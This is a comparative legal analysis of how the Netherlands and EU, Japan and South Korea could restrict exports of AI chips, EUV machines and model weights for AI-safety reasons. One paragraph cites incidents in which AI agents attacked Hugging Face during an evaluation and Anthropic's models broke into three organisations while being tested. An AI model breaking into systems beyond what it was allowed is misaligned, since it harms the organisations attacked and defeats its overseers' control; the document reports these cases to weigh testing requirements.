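Suppose measure A applies to processors with a Total Processing Performance of at least 6,000, the threshold already in the EU and Japanese lists. For memory, officials could copy the American method of dividing a stack's bandwidth by its area. The buyer would need a report from an outside evaluator on whether its AI systems can help with cyberattacks or pathogens, and whether they act against instructions.

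| Question | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the purpose fit? | Public security, for a national list | International peace and security, for the gravest dangers | National security, or people's safety |
| Are the chips in scope? | Yes, if an army could use them | Yes, as integrated circuits | Yes |
| What triggers the control? | The EU list, or a Dutch list for other memory | A specification in METI's ordinance | A listing agreed with other governments, or a special measure |
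| What may the officer weigh? | "All relevant considerations" | Security, and probably nothing else | National security, under published guidelines |
| What would a court examine? | The threat, milder measures and consistency | The purpose of the power and the minimum control | The same, and the limits of delegation |

In the Netherlands, an officer acting on Sjoerdsma's authority would refuse an export licence for a listed processor under Article 15 of the Dual-Use Regulation. For memory that is not on the EU list, Sjoerdsma would sign a ministerial regulation under Article 9. If the processors qualify for the general authorisation EU001, the measure would affect a careless laboratory in India or the Gulf but not one in California.

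A customer can prove that it has tested its models, so measure A avoids one weakness of a general ban on sales to AI companies, under which no exporter could prove that a customer will never have an accident. *Leifer*, in which the Court of Justice allowed Germany to make exporters prove civilian use, is therefore a better precedent for measure A than for a general ban. The AI Act also helps with consistency, because developers of the most capable models must already test them if they sell in the EU.

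The threshold would be harder to defend. A processor that just meets it can perform 375 trillion 16-bit calculations per second (6,000 ÷ 16). The time it would need to reach the AI Act's training threshold is

10^25 ÷ (375 × 10^12) ≈ 2.7 × 10^10 seconds, or about 850 years.

A thousand such processors would need about ten months at full speed, and ten thousand about one month. So a court could reasonably ask why a university that ordered ten processors needed a safety report. The minister could exempt small orders, provided officials added up each buyer's purchases.

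The exporter's best argument in the Netherlands would be that testing does not prevent the harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations while the company was testing them. A minister who cited these incidents would be requiring the activity during which they happened. The minister would probably answer that the report must also cover how the laboratory isolates its systems during tests. A measure can be suitable without removing the whole danger, so a judge would probably respond to this objection by examining the quality of the condition rather than striking it down.

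In Japan, METI already lists the processors, and its minister could add a memory threshold to the ordinance under Article 48(1) of FEFTA. Refusing licences would raise the same problem as the 1969 exhibition case, that officials were using a power for a purpose other than its own. The minister's best defence would be to limit the required tests to dangers that could disturb peace between states, such as biological weapons and attacks on foreign power grids. Article 67 lets the minister attach conditions to a licence, but only the minimum needed to ensure that the permitted matters are carried out. A condition on how an American customer tests its software may exceed that minimum.

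METI would have a procedural advantage at first, because Article 55-13, in the 2017 text from Japanese Law Translation, exempts security licences from two chapters of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to give reasons for refusing an application. But an exporter that asked for a review would be entitled to a public hearing where it could present evidence, and METI would then find it difficult to keep an AI-safety reason out of the record.

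The South Korean trade minister would add memory to the strategic items by notice under Article 19 of the Foreign Trade Act. SK hynix would object that no other government had agreed to control memory on these terms. The minister could reply that Article 19 requires cooperation on the item, not on every reason for refusing a licence. That reply is plausible if other governments control the same memory for military reasons, but it would fail if none of them control it. Without such cooperation, the minister would have to rely on the safety of people under Article 5, which suits a temporary measure after an accident better than a permanent licence system. The AI Basic Act would support a measure under either article, since it also requires South Korean developers above its threshold to assess risks.

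### Measure B: a yearly cap on machines

Measure B would stop a sale even if there were nothing wrong with the buyer. If the Netherlands allowed exports of 40 EUV machines a year, ASML could not ship a 41st, even to a chipmaker with a perfect safety record. The government would also have to count upgrades that speed up existing machines, or ASML could sell extra capacity that way.

Without an agreement, EU law offers hardly any basis for capping machine exports to slow AI development. Article 9 does not apply to EUV machines, because they are on the EU list, and the pace of development is not in itself a threat to public security. The minister could cap exports of the less accurate scanners that remain on the Dutch list, but that would do little to slow the most advanced chipmaking. Article 10 of the general export regulation allows quantitative restrictions, but only for reasons such as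 security and health, so the minister would have to prove that fewer machines meant fewer accidents.

ASML could also cite the government's own statements against a cap. In its 2026 answers on the MATCH Act, the Dutch government said that under the Dual-Use Regulation officials judge each application on its own merits, and that export control is not an export ban. A cap contradicts both statements once the yearly number is used up. Sjoerdsma gave exporters another argument in November, when he complained that Washington was demanding new limits on allies' equipment while sending very advanced AI chips to China. "That doesn't add up", he told parliament, according to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). A Dutch cap on machines that left chip sales alone would be open to the same objection.

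Japan has capped exports to an ally before, when MITI limited car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year in 1981 to calm a trade dispute. But the reason was economic, and WTO rules have since prohibited such voluntary restraints. For measure B, the Cabinet would need to find under Article 48(1) that sending machines to particular destinations interfered with international peace. Article 48(2) lets the METI minister extend a licence requirement to other destinations, but only to make the original control effective. Using it to ration sales to every country would make this supplementary power the main control. Under Article 48(3) the minister could in principle require approval for any machine, but none of the permitted reasons covers pace. Tokyo Electron would raise this objection, and the government would have no convincing answer without new legislation or a Cabinet decision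 under Article 10 after an accident.

The South Korean minister has the most suitable tool, because Article 11 expressly allows limits on quantity. A cap would affect companies such as Hanmi Semiconductor, whose machines stack the layers of high-bandwidth memory. But the reasons in Article 11 include developing science and technology, which a cap would be meant to slow. Under Article 5 the minister would have to show that withholding machines protected lives, even though competitors in other countries could supply replacements. Hanmi could object that the minister was using trade policy to stop lawful progress, and that objection would probably succeed.

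**With a binding agreement.** If the governments signed a treaty that named the machines and fixed a yearly quota for each supplier country, Japan's METI minister could require approval under Article 48(3), which covers treaty obligations. The minister, acting under a Cabinet Order, could then refuse applications above the quota. Exporters would have more procedural protection than under measure A, because Article 55-13 does not exempt these approvals from the Administrative Procedure Act. METI would have to set criteria for dividing the quota and give reasons to the companies it refused.

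In South Korea, the trade minister could designate the machines under the treaty ground of Article 11 and divide the quota each year. Exporters in both countries could still question the details, such as a division that favoured one company, but could no longer demand proof that a single machine caused an accident.

Unlike Japan and South Korea, the Netherlands could not conclude a treaty on export quotas on its own, because trade policy belongs to the EU. The EU would have to join the treaty or authorise its members to do so. Dutch officials could then treat it as an international commitment under Article 15 and refuse licences above the cap. Because ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, one authority could count all the exports. But the Commission would have to remove the machines from EU001, or sales to the United States would continue without individual licences. ASML would object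 that Article 15 is for judging applications and does not say how to divide a quota. A short EU regulation would answer that objection, as one did when the EU implemented the Kimberley Process for rough diamonds.

### Measure C: a licence for model weights

In response to an American export-control decision restricting AI models in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users, including Americans, according to a letter from the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs (Aerdts, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*). The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate considered the direct effect on competitiveness small for the time being (*Beantwoording vragen Volt over AI*, 2026).

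Measure C is narrower. A company would need a licence to copy the weights to a server outside the EU or sell them to a foreign customer. Querying a model in a Dutch data centre from Seoul would not require one, because the user receives only text.

Exporting model weights can lead to harm in far fewer steps than exporting a lithography machine. A thief or careless buyer with the weights has the dangerous system itself and needs only computers to run it. The export also cannot be undone, because the recipient can copy the weights. These facts would help the government show a genuine threat and explain why it had to act before the transfer.

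In the Netherlands, Sjoerdsma could sign a list of models under Article 9 and the Strategic Services Act on public security grounds. The list could cover models that meet the AI Act's training threshold. The licensing officer could consider who would hold the weights and how well they would protect them. A court would ask whether a less restrictive rule would be enough, and the developer would point to its duty under the AI Act to protect its models. The minister could answer that this duty does not protect a copy the developer has sold to someone outside the EU.

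The developer's better objection is that the Dutch act lets the minister control electronic transfers only of "software" and "technology", and weights are neither. Software normally means a program, and weights are data that a program reads. Technology normally means the information needed to make or use goods. The minister could answer that the program and the weights are useless without each other, so they form one piece of software. American officials instead classified weights as technology in a January 2025 rule, which the government abandoned that May. If a Dutch judge rejected both descriptions, parliament would have to amend the act. The EU definition is less of an obstacle because under it dual-use items "include" software and technology, and so may include other things.

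A company could still send the weights to another EU country that had no such control and export them from there. A developer could also publish the weights online, and the exception for software in the public domain would then probably apply. Requiring a licence before publication would close this gap, but it would restrict researchers' freedom of expression, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

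South Korean law has a better definition, because trade under the Foreign Trade Act includes "intangible goods in an electronic form" (in the Republic of Korea's translation). The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy lists an article on these goods in the enforcement decree, as amended in October 2024. The decree covers software and other digital material that the minister designates, so the minister could probably include weights by notice. To justify the restriction, the minister would cite the safety of people, a ground in Article 5. That article's heading was unchanged in the June 2022 version of the Act (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, 2022). Using Article 19 would require other governments' cooperation.

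A South Korean developer would argue that the National Assembly had already decided, in the AI Basic Act, how to deal with dangerous models, and had done so without restricting exports. The minister could answer that the Act deals with models that affect the South Korean market or its users, and does not let officials stop a sale to a careless foreign buyer. A court would look closely at why the minister considered existing duties insufficient, and at whether developers could clearly tell from the threshold which models needed a licence.

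Japanese law fits measure C least well. The Cabinet would have to add weights to its *Foreign Exchange Order* (1980), made partly under Article 25 of FEFTA, and the METI minister would then decide on applications. But Article 25(1) covers only technology for particular goods, so it does not cover a general model. METI could list only specialised models, such as those for designing missiles, and that would not be a rule about frontier AI. METI could also use the power over other services in Article 25(6) if a treaty required this or the Cabinet had decided to act under Article 10.

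There is also a gap when a company moves weights to its own foreign server, because METI's power over electronic transmission applies only if the transmission starts from equipment in Japan. A company that trained its model in Oregon could copy it to Singapore without using equipment in Japan. But a sale to a foreign customer would be a transaction, which Article 25(1) covers wherever the file is, provided that weights qualify as technology.

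### The results compared

In the table, "clear" means the law's current text covers the measure fairly plainly. "Arguable" means a competent lawyer could defend the measure but might lose. "Needs new law" means the measure would probably fail under the current text.

| Measure | Netherlands and EU | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chips for buyers that test | Arguable: officials may weigh many factors, but EU001 may exempt American buyers of processors | Arguable: only for dangers that could disturb international peace | Arguable: national security fits, but a listing needs other governments |
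| B: cap without an agreement | Needs new law: pace is not public security, and Article 9 excludes EUV machines | Needs new law: no permitted reason covers pace | Needs new law: Article 11 allows quotas, but not for this reason |
| B: cap under a binding agreement | Arguable: officials could refuse licences, but EU001 must change and the quota lacks rules | Clear: Article 48(3) covers treaty obligations | Clear: Article 11 covers treaty obligations and quotas |
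| C: licence for model weights | Arguable: public security fits, but weights may be neither software nor technology | Needs new law: Article 25 covers technology for particular goods | Arguable: Article 5 protects safety, if the minister designates weights |

### What a military reason would add

A government that doubted its AI-safety argument could add a military one. This would be easy for measure A because the processors are already on the lists for military reasons. The officer could refuse a buyer who might pass the chips to an army, as licensing officers in all three countries ordinarily do. A military argument would also make it easier for South Korea to get other governments to agree on a list entry for memory, and a Japanese minister would no longer have to read "international peace and security" so broadly.

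A military reason would also strengthen the legal case for measure C. Members of the Dutch parliament asked about the risks of a model whose ability to find software faults could serve both attack and defence, according to Security.NL's *Kamervragen over wereldwijd uitschakelen van AI-modellen Fable en Mythos*. An army's cyber unit could use the same ability, so the weights would be a dual-use item on any sensible reading. In Japan, a military reason would satisfy the purpose of Article 25, though METI would still have to connect the model with particular goods, such as military equipment for cyberattacks. That would change the Japanese verdict on measure C from "needs new law" to "arguable" for some models.

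But the military reason would not support every refusal. If METI listed memory to keep it from foreign armies, it would gain no power over a civilian laboratory with poor testing practices, and the laboratory's supplier could cite the stated reason in court to challenge a refusal. The same problem would arise if a Dutch developer wanted to send weights to a civilian partner in an allied country.

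Mixed reasons also make a government's motives harder to believe. The Dutch licensing test of 2023 combined preventing undesired military use with preserving the country's lead in chip technology, NH Nieuws' *Kabinet bevestigt exportbeperking chipmachinemaker ASML naar China* reported. When the government revoked some of ASML's licences the following year, the MP Femke Zeedijk said people had the impression that it had economic reasons as well as security ones, Asia Financial reported. If the government added a military reason to measure A and then refused mostly Chinese buyers, other countries would have grounds to see the safety tests as a pretext.

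A more honest regulation would state both reasons and give each its own test. An officer could refuse a buyer for its military ties or for its lack of adequate safety testing, and would have to record which. If a court rejected the safety reason, the military refusals could still stand. The records would also show how often the government had refused a civilian buyer for safety alone. If it never had, while military refusals accumulated, it could hardly claim to be restricting exports because of the dangers of AI itself.
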